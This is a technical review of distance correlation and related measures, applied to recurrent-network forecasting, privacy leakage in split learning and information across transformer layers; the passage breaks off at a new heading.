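The study gives this formula in full, so the lowest possible error is easy to derive. The new noise is independent of all earlier values, and the variance of the series is the same at every time. After standardising,

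$$1=0.8^2\times1+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=0.36.$$

No forecaster can have an expected error below 0.36. The 10-input network's error was 0.496, so it removed 0.504 of the 0.64 that was predictable, or about 79 per cent.

The 6-input network had an error of 1.18. An AR(8) series of this form is eight independent series interleaved, so the six most recent values don't help predict the next one, and the lowest possible error with six inputs is 1. Salazar and Banerjee correctly say that this network lacks the value it needs. They also suggest that it can't adjust its weights well enough, but no choice of weights could make up for the missing value.

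In the heat map, steps 1 to 6 of the smaller network closely match steps 5 to 10 of the larger one. The final states are therefore similar, even though one network forecasts fairly well and the other can't forecast at all. This is probably because the two networks have just received the same value of the series at matching steps.

Another heat map compares windows of 10 and 20 values of an AR(6) series, also with a coefficient of 0.8. It shows diagonal streaks six steps apart, which the researchers take as a sign that both networks detected the lag. But values six places apart in this series have a correlation of 0.8, so states that mostly reflect their newest input would produce such streaks without any training. The errors were 0.501 for the shorter window and 0.490 for the longer one. The researchers suggest that the longer window may help because the pattern repeats more often within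 it. But the errors differ by only about one standard error, and the values at lags 12 and 18 add nothing once the value at lag 6 is known.

They found little difference between ReLU and tanh networks on an AR(1) series, or between networks with 8 and 128 units on an ARMA(1,2) series, and concluded that window size matters more than activation function or number of units. The AR(8) errors support the claim about window size, since a window has to include the relevant lag. For activation function and number of units, they cite the symmetry of the heat maps. But a heat map with low values everywhere could also be symmetric, so judging whether two networks have similar states requires looking at the values along the diagonal.

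### An accurate forecast after a 52 per cent loss

The AR(5) result is the clearest evidence that a fall in R need not mean lost information. R falls from 0.916 to 0.436, yet the forecast error is only 0.100. The final layer computes the forecast as a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. For an error of 0.1, this sum must have a correlation of at least √(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.95 with the target. The peak R would correspond to a correlation of about 0.94 if it came from two normal variables. By this rough comparison, the last state is as useful for forecasting as the state at the peak.

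R falls because the last state also contains values that don't matter for this target. The correlations for AR(5) peak only at lags 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the series appears to be five independent series interleaved. The network applies the same weights at every step, so it has no simple way to single out the important value when it arrives. It has to keep the latest value of all five series, and four of them only add irrelevant distance between windows. The same thing happened in the four-point example with one stretched coordinate.

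A rough calculation, which isn't from the study, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the last state consists of perfect copies of the latest k values, all independent, normal and equally large, and that one of them has correlation ρ with the target. If k is 5 or more, R is approximately

$$R\approx\frac{0.94\,\rho}{k^{1/4}}.$$

Estimating ρ from the highest R for each series gives 0.94 for AR(5), 0.965 for AR(10) and 0.975 for AR(20). With these values, R at the last step would be about 0.59, 0.51 and 0.43 even if the network forgot nothing, and the percentage-loss measure would show losses of 35, 46 and 55 per cent. The reported losses are 52, 59 and 63 per cent.

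So even a perfect memory would show a loss that grows with the lag, including the rapid early fall that Salazar and Banerjee describe. For AR(20), R would drop from 0.96 after one value to about 0.61 after five, and then only to 0.43 after all twenty.

In their additional experiments, R at the last step was loosely related to forecast error. They repeated the study with 128 units, with a learning rate ten times higher, and with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) in the final layer.

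| Network | AR(5): last R | AR(5): error | AR(10): last R | AR(10): error | AR(20): last R | AR(20): error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.436 | 0.100 | 0.391 | 0.672 | 0.356 | 1.281 |
| 128 units | 0.449 | 0.070 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.378 | 1.112 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.416 | 0.070 | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.346 | 1.111 |
| Dropout | 0.457 | 0.174 | 0.423 | 1.210 | 0.368 | 1.292 |

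They present these results as evidence that the pattern is consistent, and the information loss and the forecast error do rise with the lag in every version. But for AR(10), the error varies threefold between versions while R stays between 0.39 and 0.43. For AR(5), the network with the highest R at the last step has the largest error. Dropout in the final layer may explain part of this, since it can make the forecast worse without changing the hidden states much.

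The network has a smaller loss and error on the ARMA(10,1) series than on the AR(10) series. The researchers suggest that the moving-average term gives the network extra information. That is plausible, because the term makes neighbouring values correlated, so recent inputs become useful for the forecast. If so, the task is easier, and the comparison doesn't show that the network remembers more.

### Where a real loss remains

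The network does fail on the longer lags, but the evidence for this is its forecast error. For AR(20), the state at step 1 depends on only one value of the series, and its R with the target is 0.964. If ρ is about 0.975, multiplying that value by a constant would give an error of about 0.05. After 19 more steps, the network's error is 1.281. For AR(10), an error of about 0.07 should be possible, but the reported error is 0.672.

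The data-processing inequality also holds from step to step for the AR(20) series. If its only coefficient is at lag 20, as the correlations suggest, the later values in the window are independent of both the first value and the target. Information about the target then cannot increase after step 1. The poor forecast doesn't prove that it fell, however, because the final layer may have failed to extract a signal that was still there.

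Short training is another possible cause. With about 3,180 training windows in batches of 64, 35 epochs give roughly 1,750 weight updates, at a learning rate of only 0.0001. Raising the rate tenfold cut the AR(10) error from 0.672 to 0.438, so some of the shortfall is due to this training setup and not to a fixed limit on what Elman networks can remember.

The same caution applies to the claim that recurrent networks can't adequately model moving-average series. In *Recurrent Networks and NARMA Modeling*, Connor, Atlas and Martin (1991) argued that recurrent networks can model series with nonlinear moving-average parts that feedforward networks and linear models handle badly. For an MA(1) series, the hidden state only has to keep a running estimate of the last noise term, $e_t=z_t-\theta e_{t-1}$. This equation has the same form as the Elman update without the activation function.

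### Missing controls and later work

Salazar and Banerjee would need results for untrained networks to show that the hidden states learn the lags, but they don't report any. The high R at step 1 for AR(20) comes from a state that has received one relevant number. Random weights would probably give nearly the same R, because almost any state that varies with that number depends strongly on the target. The ordinary autocorrelations, which involve no network, peak at the same lags.

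A linear regression on the 20 inputs would be a good benchmark for the forecasts, because the best forecast for AR series with normal noise is linear and 3,180 windows are plenty for estimating 20 coefficients. A second regression, from each hidden state to the target, would act as a probe. If it predicted the target well from the last state of the AR(20) network, the final layer would be at fault. If it did well at step 1 and badly at step 20, the network would have lost the signal or changed it into a form that no linear readout can use.

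The study also lacks a comparison with LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that help them keep a value over many steps. Such a comparison could show whether the simple Elman update causes the information loss, though gates don't eliminate it. *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) tested how far back networks could reproduce random inputs. Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs (another gated design) could all do so only over a very short distance, well below the maximum set by information theory.

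Salazar's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Time Series Forecasting* (2025), repeats the Elman experiments with the same results and proposes applying distance correlation to attention mechanisms and transformers in future work. It treats the results for moving-average and GARCH series as fundamental limitations of recurrent networks, and develops forecasting methods based on dynamical systems as an alternative. One figure includes a GARCH series and, according to its caption, one of the new methods captures the noisy components. Unless that series also had a predictable mean, no method could forecast those components from past values.

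*Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) studies the same question theoretically, for a broad class of nonlinear ARMA models that can include outside variables. It derives upper limits on a recurrent network's forecast error and splits that error into approximation error, which depends on how well the network can represent the process that generated the series, and estimation error, which arises because the network learns from limited data. The AR(10) and AR(20) results could involve either kind of error, and a fall in R from one step to another isn't enough to tell them apart.

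## How much of the input survives in a layer: split learning

In split learning, a client and a server train one network without the client sharing its raw data. The client, which might be a hospital, runs the first few layers on its own records and sends the activations to the server, which runs the remaining layers. During training, the server also returns the gradients that the client needs to adjust its weights. Using a trained network this way is called split inference. The server may still be able to rebuild the records from the activations. Researchers have measured this leakage using the distance correlation between the inputs and the activations, so a high score is undesirable here.

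### Heartbeats in plain view

Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, trained a convolutional network to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five types. Each heartbeat was a series of 128 values, and each convolutional layer had 16 channels. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.9 per cent when they split it.

To measure leakage, they computed the distance correlation between a heartbeat and each channel's output for it, then averaged the scores over 10,000 heartbeats. Their formula appears to give R. The top channels scored 0.89 when the client ran two convolutional layers and 0.86 when it ran three. Even with eight layers, the highest score was 0.69. Adding layers therefore gave little protection by this measure, lowered accuracy, and gave the client more computing to do, which split learning is meant to avoid. Adding random noise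 to the activations worked better, but the strongest setting cut accuracy to about 50 per cent.

Abuadbba and colleagues calculated these scores in an unusual way. They shrank each heartbeat signal to the length of the channel's output and compared the two curves, so each row of the distance tables stood for a moment in time. The score measures how closely the channel's output matches the shape of the heartbeat, and it isn't comparable with a score computed across many inputs.

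It also lacks a baseline. The researchers centered each heartbeat segment on its main peak, which gives all heartbeats a similar outline, so a channel might score quite high even against another patient's heartbeat. Comparing each channel with other patients' heartbeats would show how much of the 0.89 is specific to the patient.

Abuadbba and colleagues plotted individual channels beside the original heartbeat signals, and some of the curves looked much alike. They describe the heartbeats as reconstructed, though they didn't train a decoder, a model that predicts the input from the activations. The resemblance is good evidence of a leak, since anyone who receives such a channel can see the heartbeat in it. If no channel had resembled the input, that would have been weak evidence of safety, because a decoder might still recover the heartbeat by combining all 16 channels.

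### Training a layer to hide its input

In NoPeek, Vepakomma and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\alpha_1\,R(X,Z)+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{CE}(Y_{\text{true}},Y).$$

X is a batch of raw inputs and Z is the batch of activations that the client sends. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The two weights set the balance between privacy and accuracy. The published code computes the uncorrected R.

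The client can compute the first term without the server. Vepakomma and colleagues also propose a preparatory phase that takes place before the client sends anything. It lowers the activations' distance correlation with the inputs while preserving their distance correlation with the labels. Without this phase, the first rounds of training would expose activations that the penalty had barely changed.

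The NoPeek paper tests the method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, UTKFace (face photographs labelled by age, race and gender) and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. It reports that R fell from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller fall in accuracy. On UTKFace, the protected network's accuracy was 0.82, whereas adding enough uniform noise to prevent reconstruction reduced accuracy to chance.

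Their reconstruction test assumes that an attacker has some raw images and the matching activations. They trained a decoder on 90 per cent of the validation images and tested it on the other 10 per cent. With NoPeek, most of the reconstructed faces were unidentifiable and tended towards the average face. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would produce the average face if it could not tell people apart, so this one had evidently extracted little. In the retinal images, the decoder lost some fine blood vessels without NoPeek and more with it.

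In another experiment, Vepakomma and colleagues penalised distance correlation with race instead of with the whole image. The reconstructed faces again became less recognisable, although the decoder's training didn't involve race.

All these results depend on the decoder. Vepakomma and colleagues acknowledge that a better design might exist, and their CIFAR-10 decoder was imperfect even on the unprotected network.

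### Stronger attacks

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, argue that a failed attack should count as a "non-detection", which places no upper limit on what another attack could recover. The attack itself may also be faulty. In one set of experiments they re-examined, only four of 24 required probes had passed their calibration checks. In another, a shifted index caused a test intended to measure recovery of the current word fragment to measure prediction of the next one instead.

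They also describe a system in which the client sent the server gradients as well as activations. Attacks that used only the activations stayed within the privacy limit, but attacks that used both exceeded it. Distance correlation between inputs and activations would not have measured the leakage through the gradients.

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, reconstructed private inputs despite the distance-correlation penalty. They consider the defence reasonable against a server that follows the protocol and only observes. But a malicious server can train the client's layers to produce activations that it knows how to invert. A large enough penalty can stop this, but only by preventing the network from learning anything useful. The server can also counter the penalty by strengthening its own training signal. They also explain that activations can have a low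 distance correlation with the input and still allow it to be reconstructed precisely.

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) reports an attack that reconstructs inputs despite NoPeek in split inference, where the network is already trained. The attack relies on a generative image model and takes a lot of computation.

*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a distance-correlation defence with several others. The attacker knew the client's layers and had the full training set. The table gives classification accuracy and the decoder's mean squared error on test images for CIFAR-10 and for FaceScrub, a face-recognition data set. All the defences include a bottleneck, a narrow layer with eight channels, so the table also shows the effect of the bottleneck alone. The defences ResSFL and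 PATROL train the network against a simulated attacker.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 decoder error | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub decoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86% | 0.0014 | 86.69% | 0.0011 |
| Bottleneck alone | 90.87% | 0.0041 | 85.12% | 0.0025 |
| Distance correlation | 89.52% | 0.0082 | 83.42% | 0.0038 |
| ResSFL | 89.68% | 0.0240 | 79.60% | 0.0112 |
| PATROL | 89.58% | 0.0293 | 79.18% | 0.0118 |

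On CIFAR-10, the distance-correlation penalty doubles the decoder's error compared with the bottleneck alone, but this still gives little protection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, always guessing the average colour would give an error of about 0.06, so the decoder still recovers about 87 per cent of the variation in the pixels. PATROL has more than three times the error at the same accuracy. The comparison is less clear on FaceScrub, where ResSFL and PATROL lose about four more percentage points of accuracy. The table also has only one setting per defence, and a heavier distance-correlation penalty might have given a larger error.

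### Low R with perfect recovery

R can be low even when the input can be recovered exactly. Suppose that each input consists of 400 independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance, and that the layer multiplies the first number by 1,000 and passes on the other 399 unchanged. The first number then dominates the distances between the layer's outputs, like the stretched coordinate in the four-point example, so R between layer and input is close to R between that number alone and the whole input. This is about 0.21 by the approximation used for the recurrent networks, 0.94 divided by the fourth root of the number of values.

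That is slightly below the 0.22 that NoPeek reached, yet a decoder can recover every input exactly by dividing one entry by 1,000.

The upward bias of the uncorrected R is smaller when a layer's activity varies along only a few directions. Training with the penalty could therefore push a network to make a few directions very strong, which can lower the penalty even if the network discards nothing about the input.

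Averaging over pairs causes a separate problem, because it can hide the full exposure of a few inputs. Suppose the layer sends a random one in a hundred inputs unaltered and a row of zeros for the rest. The people behind the unaltered inputs have no privacy, but only one pair in 10,000 consists of two such inputs, and a rough calculation for the same 400 numbers gives an R of about 0.02.

If R is 1, the layer preserves the input's geometry, so a decoder can recover the input completely. A high corrected score is therefore a good reason to worry that a layer reveals its input, but a low score doesn't prove that the layer is safe.

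### What a guarantee would need

A guarantee has to cover the best possible decoder. For squared error, that decoder outputs the average of all the inputs that could have produced the activations z, weighted by their probabilities. Xia and colleagues write its error per input dimension as

$$\xi=\frac1d\,E\big[\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x|z)\big]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2H(x|z)/d},$$

where d is the number of input dimensions. The first expression is the average variance that remains in each dimension once z is known. The inequality holds because a normal distribution has the most entropy for a given covariance, so a high remaining entropy H(x|z) requires a high remaining variance. No decoder can have a lower average error than this, however much data its designer has. In the example with 400 numbers, z determines x exactly, H(x|z) is minus infinity, and the bound is correctly 0.

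H(x|z) is hard to estimate. Xia and colleagues add noise to the activations and approximate their distribution with a mixture of normal distributions. They also need the entropy of the images, but they can't calculate it, so they substitute a constant. Their training method can still increase H(x|z), but the resulting estimate doesn't guarantee a particular minimum error.

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, start from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the activations respond to small changes in the input. They assume normal noise with variance σ² in each activation, which gives

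$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^{\top}J,$$

where J contains the rate of change of every activation with respect to every pixel. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a decoder that is right on average for every input has an error covariance of at least $F^{-1}$. Deng and colleagues convert F into an entropy and call the result FSInfo. Their comparison of leakage measures lists distance correlation as easy to compute but without any lower bound on the attacker's error.

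FSInfo's bound covers only unbiased decoders, and a trained decoder is usually biased because it fills in missing detail from what it has learned about typical images. FSInfo also depends on the size of the activations relative to the assumed noise. Multiplying all the activations by 10 raises FSInfo by log 10, or about 2.3, but doesn't change R. A decoder that receives the activations without noise can still reconstruct the input exactly as well as before.

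Deng and colleagues also tested how well each measure tracks a decoder's error at four split points in each of two networks, VGG-5 and ResNet-18. FSInfo had a correlation of 0.99 with the decoder's error in both networks, stronger than distance correlation or an estimate of mutual information. But four points per network are very few, and any measure that falls steadily with depth will correlate strongly with an error that rises with depth. A harder test would use networks trained to minimise R, since a measure can track leakage in ordinary networks but stop doing so once a network is trained to lower it.

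Deng and colleagues measured FSInfo in networks trained with NoPeek, and it was lower than in unprotected ones. This supports the view that NoPeek does more than reduce the distance correlation it is trained to reduce. In the protected VGG-5, FSInfo rose from the fourth split point to the fifth, and they suggest that NoPeek may protect the first fully connected layer less well. But the network computes the activations at the fifth point from those at the fourth, so the best possible decoder can't reconstruct the input better from the fifth. FSInfo probably rose because the activations at the fifth point respond more strongly to the input, relative to the fixed noise.

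### A cheap training signal

Distance correlation is still attractive during training because it needs only two distance tables per batch and no second network. FSInfo needs derivatives for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and Deng and colleagues had to simplify F and shrink the images to make the calculation manageable.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, also chose distance correlation because it takes little computation. They combined it with penalties on linear correlation and on the number of active units, and with a narrower client network. They report a reconstruction error about 30 per cent higher than that of the best existing defence, with an average loss of 3 per cent in accuracy. Because they used these measures together, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from distance correlation. They did, however, judge the result by reconstruction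 attacks and a separate estimate of mutual information, rather than by the score they had trained the network to lower.

The penalty can also be combined with methods that have a firmer theoretical basis. When Xia and colleagues added their entropy term to the distance-correlation penalty, the decoder's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0082 to 0.0093 and classification accuracy rose from 89.52 to 89.80 per cent. Anyone who uses the penalty should still confirm that a decoder can reconstruct inputs from unprotected activations, then train a new decoder of the same kind on the protected ones.

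## Language models: how dependence on the output changes with depth

Most studies that follow a language model's layers from input to output use measures related to distance correlation: mutual information estimated from clusters, kernel-based estimates of entropy, HSIC, or cosine distance. Like R, these measures are based on the distances or angles between activation vectors, so changes in the vectors' geometry also affect them. One well-known study uses distance correlation to compare summary scores for each layer rather than to compare activations with outputs.

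A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, a transformer has one activation vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Most of these studies follow the hidden state at a single token's position.

### Three training objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data with three objectives. A left-to-right language model predicts the next token. A masked language model, such as BERT, recovers tokens that the training procedure has hidden or replaced. A translation encoder encodes a sentence for a separate network that generates the translation.

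Each layer had 512 units, so they couldn't bin every unit as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did. Instead, they collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the states into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between a state's cluster and a token.

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. The translation encoder lost less information about its input. In the masked model, when the input token was also the correct output, information about that token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first stage context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

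Clustering groups states by distance, so it has the same weakness as R. In the four-point example with one stretched coordinate, splitting the layer's outputs into two clusters recovers the full bit about the label when c is 0.1 and none of it when c is 10. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional samples, and they switched to a form of CCA for their later experiments.

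### How one position can gain information

The masked model's recovery seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, but Voita and colleagues point out that the inequality applies to entire layers. A single hidden state also draws on other positions, through attention. In a left-to-right model, the state at position t in the next layer is a function of all the states up to that position:

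$$h_t^{(\ell+1)}=F\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\big),$$

so the inequality gives only

$$I(Y;h_t^{(\ell+1)})\le I(Y;h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}).$$

The right-hand side can be much larger than $I(Y;h_t^{(\ell)})$. For example, in "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" starts out the same whichever country the sentence names. It contains no information that favours "Paris" over "Rome" until attention adds information from "France".

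This makes a rise possible but doesn't explain why estimates often rise gradually over many layers. Attention in the first block (an attention step followed by a small feedforward network) can already reach every earlier position. Even a faint trace of "France" would count in full towards the exact mutual information if it distinguished the prompts. So a gradual rise probably also reflects the answer becoming more prominent in the hidden state.

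### InfoRidge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, introduced InfoRidge, a method that estimates the mutual information between each layer's hidden state and the correct next token. They take the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, represent the correct token by its embedding (the vector the network uses for it as input), and scale all vectors to length 1.

The estimate starts from a table of similarities between the N prompts in a batch, using the same Gaussian kernel as HSIC with σ = 1. Dividing the table by N makes its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities in an entropy formula:

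$$H(G)=-\sum_k\lambda_k\log\lambda_k.$$

If all the hidden states are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. The more the states spread out, the higher the entropy. Chang and colleagues compute one table for the hidden states, $G_Z$, and one for the targets, $G_Y$. Multiplying matching entries, and rescaling so that the eigenvalues again add up to 1, gives a joint table. The estimate is then

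$$I(Z;Y)\approx H(G_Z)+H(G_Y)-H(G_Z\circ G_Y).$$

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on three tasks: working out family relationships from short stories (CLUTRR), answering multiple-choice common-sense questions (ECQA), and continuing number sequences. In the number task, each sequence rises by a fixed step and wraps around at a number K, with a random noise number attached to every element. Training used K = 13, and the out-of-distribution tests used other values from 5 to 25.

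Across models and tasks, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the upper-middle ones and fell towards the end. Chang and colleagues call the peak the generalisation ridge. They propose that the ridge layers hold features that transfer to new data, while the last layers increasingly memorise the training distribution. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on the number task, including the accuracy of predictions made directly from each layer.

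| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, K = 13 | Accuracy, other K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.0416 | 0.20% | 5.13% |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.20% | 35.37% |
| 9 | 0.2301 | 1.47% | 40.33% |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.40% | 56.90% |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.17% | 52.67% |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.17% | 50.00% |

### A low estimate at the most accurate layer

The estimate is almost the same at layers 6 and 12, yet predictions from layer 6 are never right and those from layer 12 usually are. Fano's inequality shows how far the final estimate is from the true mutual information. When K is 13, the answer is equally likely to be any of 13 numbers, so its entropy is 3.70 bits. An accuracy of 93.17 per cent guarantees that the final layer holds at least 3.1 of those bits. At layer 10, where the estimate peaks, accuracy guarantees only about 1.0 bit. Layer 10 may hold more than that, but the final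 layer certainly hasn't lost most of the information about the answer.

The kernel offers a likely explanation. For vectors of length 1, the similarity depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$k=e^{\cos\theta-1}.$$

If all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, every similarity is close to 1, so the layer's entropy and the estimate are both close to 0.

A calculation, which isn't from the study, shows the size of the effect. Suppose two answers are equally common and have embeddings at right angles, and the layer sends all prompts with the same answer to a single point. The layer then determines the answer and holds exactly 1 bit about it. The estimate is 0.81 bits if the layer's two points are at right angles, but only 0.04 bits if the cosine between them is 0.99. R is 1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the distances.

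Spread can also raise the estimate when there is no relationship. If the hidden states of 100 prompts are all at right angles to one another, and so are the 100 targets, the estimate is 3.9 bits however one pairs them. The same problem brings uncorrected R close to 1 for wide, unrelated layers. Chang and colleagues don't report a shuffled baseline, which would separate the effect of spread from that of a real relationship. They repeated the analysis with two other kernels and found the same trend, but those kernels also lose contrast when the vectors crowd together.

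Software may also contribute to the drop at the last layer. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 applies an extra normalisation step to the last hidden state it returns, but not to the earlier ones. If Chang and colleagues used those states as returned, layers 11 and 12 aren't strictly comparable.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how much a depth trend can depend on the estimator, although its networks are small and not language models. It compares an estimator that records only which of several regions an activation vector falls into with KSG, which uses distances to nearest neighbours. On one data set, the region-based estimate of information about the label rose with depth while the KSG estimate fell from about 2.6 to 2.4 bits. On handwritten digits, the region-based estimate rose from about 0.95 to 2.0 bits over three layers while the KSG estimate stayed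 at 2.7 to 2.8 bits. The activations already held information about the class, and deeper layers made more of it detectable by the coarser, region-based estimator.

### Evidence for a link to generalisation

The claim about generalisation rests partly on the last column of the table, where accuracy on other values of K peaks at layer 10 and then falls by about 7 percentage points. But many of those sequences can be continued without any arithmetic. A sequence with K = 7, for example, repeats after at most seven elements, so the tenth number has already appeared among the nine in the prompt. Across every K and step size in the test range, the prompt contains the answer for about 49 per cent of the out-of-distribution sequences. With K = 13 the prompt never contains the answer, because the first ten numbers are all different.

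At layer 8, the model is right on 35 per cent of the unfamiliar sequences but only 0.2 per cent of the familiar ones, far below the 8 per cent expected from guessing among 13 numbers. Copying would explain this result, since a layer that mostly promotes numbers that have already appeared would behave this way. The later layers then seem to learn the wrap-around rule for 13, which gives wrong answers for many other values of K. Chang and colleagues don't separate repeating from non-repeating sequences, so the peak at layer 10 could reflect copying more than a general ability to apply the rule.

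They also estimated the "incremental information gain" of each block, $I(\Delta Z_\ell;Y)$, where $\Delta Z_\ell=Z_\ell-Z_{\ell-1}$ is what the block adds to the hidden state. This was highest in the middle blocks. The name is misleading because the formula doesn't subtract the information about $Y$ that the state already held. A block that doubled the hidden state would score as high as the state itself while adding no information.

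Another test measured attention to the tokens that matter for the task, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. In Qwen, average attention to that option peaked at 0.23 in layer 17 and fell to 0.01 in the last layer. Chang and colleagues interpret the fall as a shift towards memorisation, but it could equally mean that attention has by then already copied the relevant information to the last position. In GPT-2 Small on the number task, attention to the signal numbers peaked at layer 8, two layers before the estimate did, as expected if attention delivers the information first.

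The most direct test changed the networks. Chang and colleagues froze all the weights and multiplied each block's contribution by an adjustable number:

$$z^{(\ell)}=z^{(\ell-1)}+\beta_\ell\,\mathrm{block}^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell-1)}).$$

They then trained only these numbers, on either familiar or out-of-distribution data. Training on familiar data gave the last blocks relatively more weight, while training on out-of-distribution data gave them less. The out-of-distribution training also raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy on other values of K from 39.3 to 65.4 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on K = 13 from 100 to 71.8 per cent.

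This is good evidence that the last blocks specialise in the fine-tuning task, but weaker evidence of memorisation. The two models fine-tuned on ECQA were tested out of distribution on CLUTRR stories, so they had to name a family relationship after being trained to answer with a letter from A to E. Llama's accuracy on these stories rose from 0 to 21.1 per cent after the adjustment. Weakening blocks that push the output towards a letter would help here even if those blocks had memorised nothing.

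InfoRidge also covers longer outputs. Qwen and Llama, without fine-tuning, wrote 50-token summaries of news articles, and Chang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer held about the entire reference summary. The estimate rose as the models wrote more. It peaked in the early-to-middle layers, earlier than in the single-token tasks. Their measure of similarity between two summaries averages over all pairs of tokens and ignores word order, so the estimate may mostly reflect topic and vocabulary, and it need not peak at the layer that matters most for choosing the next word.

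### Images and questions

Models that answer questions about pictures have separate positions for the image and the question, which makes it possible to ask where the relevant information sits. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, studied two versions of LLaVA, each with 32 layers, on six kinds of question. At every layer they averaged the image states into one vector and the question states into another, then split the information the two hold about the target into four parts:

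$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S.$$

Here R is the redundant part, which either vector supplies alone. It is unrelated to distance correlation. $U_V$ is the part that only the image positions supply, $U_L$ is the part that only the question positions supply, and S, the synergy, is the part available only from both together.

The part unique to the image positions was highest in the first layers and then fell. The part unique to the question positions rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82 per cent of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language representations early and makes its decision there. This fits the token-position argument, because the image normally comes before the question in LLaVA, so question positions can receive information from the image but not the reverse. "Language-unique" information may therefore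 have come from the image.

The total averages 22 bits in the last layer of the older model, but a layer can't hold more information about a label than the label's entropy, which is only about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common answers. The target is a task label in the main text but the model's score for the correct answer in the appendix. A continuous score has no such limit, but the number of bits then depends on the approximations. The abstract puts synergy below 2 per cent, but in the detailed results it averages 1.28 bits out of 22.28, or nearly 6 per cent.

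The decomposition also has a problem. Wu and colleagues define the redundant part as the smaller of the two separate amounts of information, and each unique part as what is left of each amount after subtracting the redundant part. One of the unique parts must then be zero. But for questions about categories, they report 15.4 bits unique to the question and 5.3 bits unique to the image, so their calculation must have differed from the published formula.

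To test their account, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question positions to the image in all 32 layers of the newer model. They predicted that the image-unique part, the synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for two of the six kinds of question. In those two, the question-unique part also rose, by 7.7 and 3.8 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of visual evidence, because the question states then depend only on the text and should generally hold less about the answer than before. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to compensation, but the network's weights were fixed, and a change in geometry that affects the estimator is at least as plausible. They describe their values as proxies and advise caution about the absolute number of bits, and the direction of the changes needs the same caution.

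### Ambiguous words

A word with two meanings gives a cleaner comparison, because only the token's context differs. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) used about 160 pairs of sentences with words such as "bear" and about 90 with words such as "mouse", whose meaning has expanded to include a computer device. They measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states at every layer of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They also turned each of these states directly into next-token probabilities and measured the KL divergence between them.

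The hidden states differed most in the middle layers and partly converged again in the late ones, while the predictions differed most in the final layers. The late difference in predictions is partly a result of selection, since Scott and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different next-token predictions. The convergence of the hidden states is not a result of this selection, and it shows that the angle between states can shrink while the difference in output grows.

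This is possible because the model computes its predictions by multiplying each hidden state by a large table of weights and then applying an exponential function. A small difference between states in the right direction can therefore change the probabilities a lot, while a large component shared by all the states keeps the cosine distance between them small. The same geometry would lower InfoRidge's estimate in the last layers without any loss of information. Both studies use GPT-2 Small, although on different tasks, so one could test this explanation by computing the average cosine between hidden states at each layer of the fine-tuned model.

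Scott and colleagues also swapped hidden states between the two sentences of a pair and then ran the rest of the network. The predictions moved towards those of the sentence the state came from, including when the swap was in late layers, so the small differences that remain there affect the output.

Some of the example sentences don't suit left-to-right models. One pair for the swapping experiment is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", and the state at that word can't depend on anything after it, so swapping the states would change nothing. Checking that the model's predictions at "bank" differ between the two sentences would have excluded this pair. Sentences that make the meaning clear before the ambiguous word, such as those ending in "wireless mouse", are a better test.

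### HSIC along a chain of reasoning

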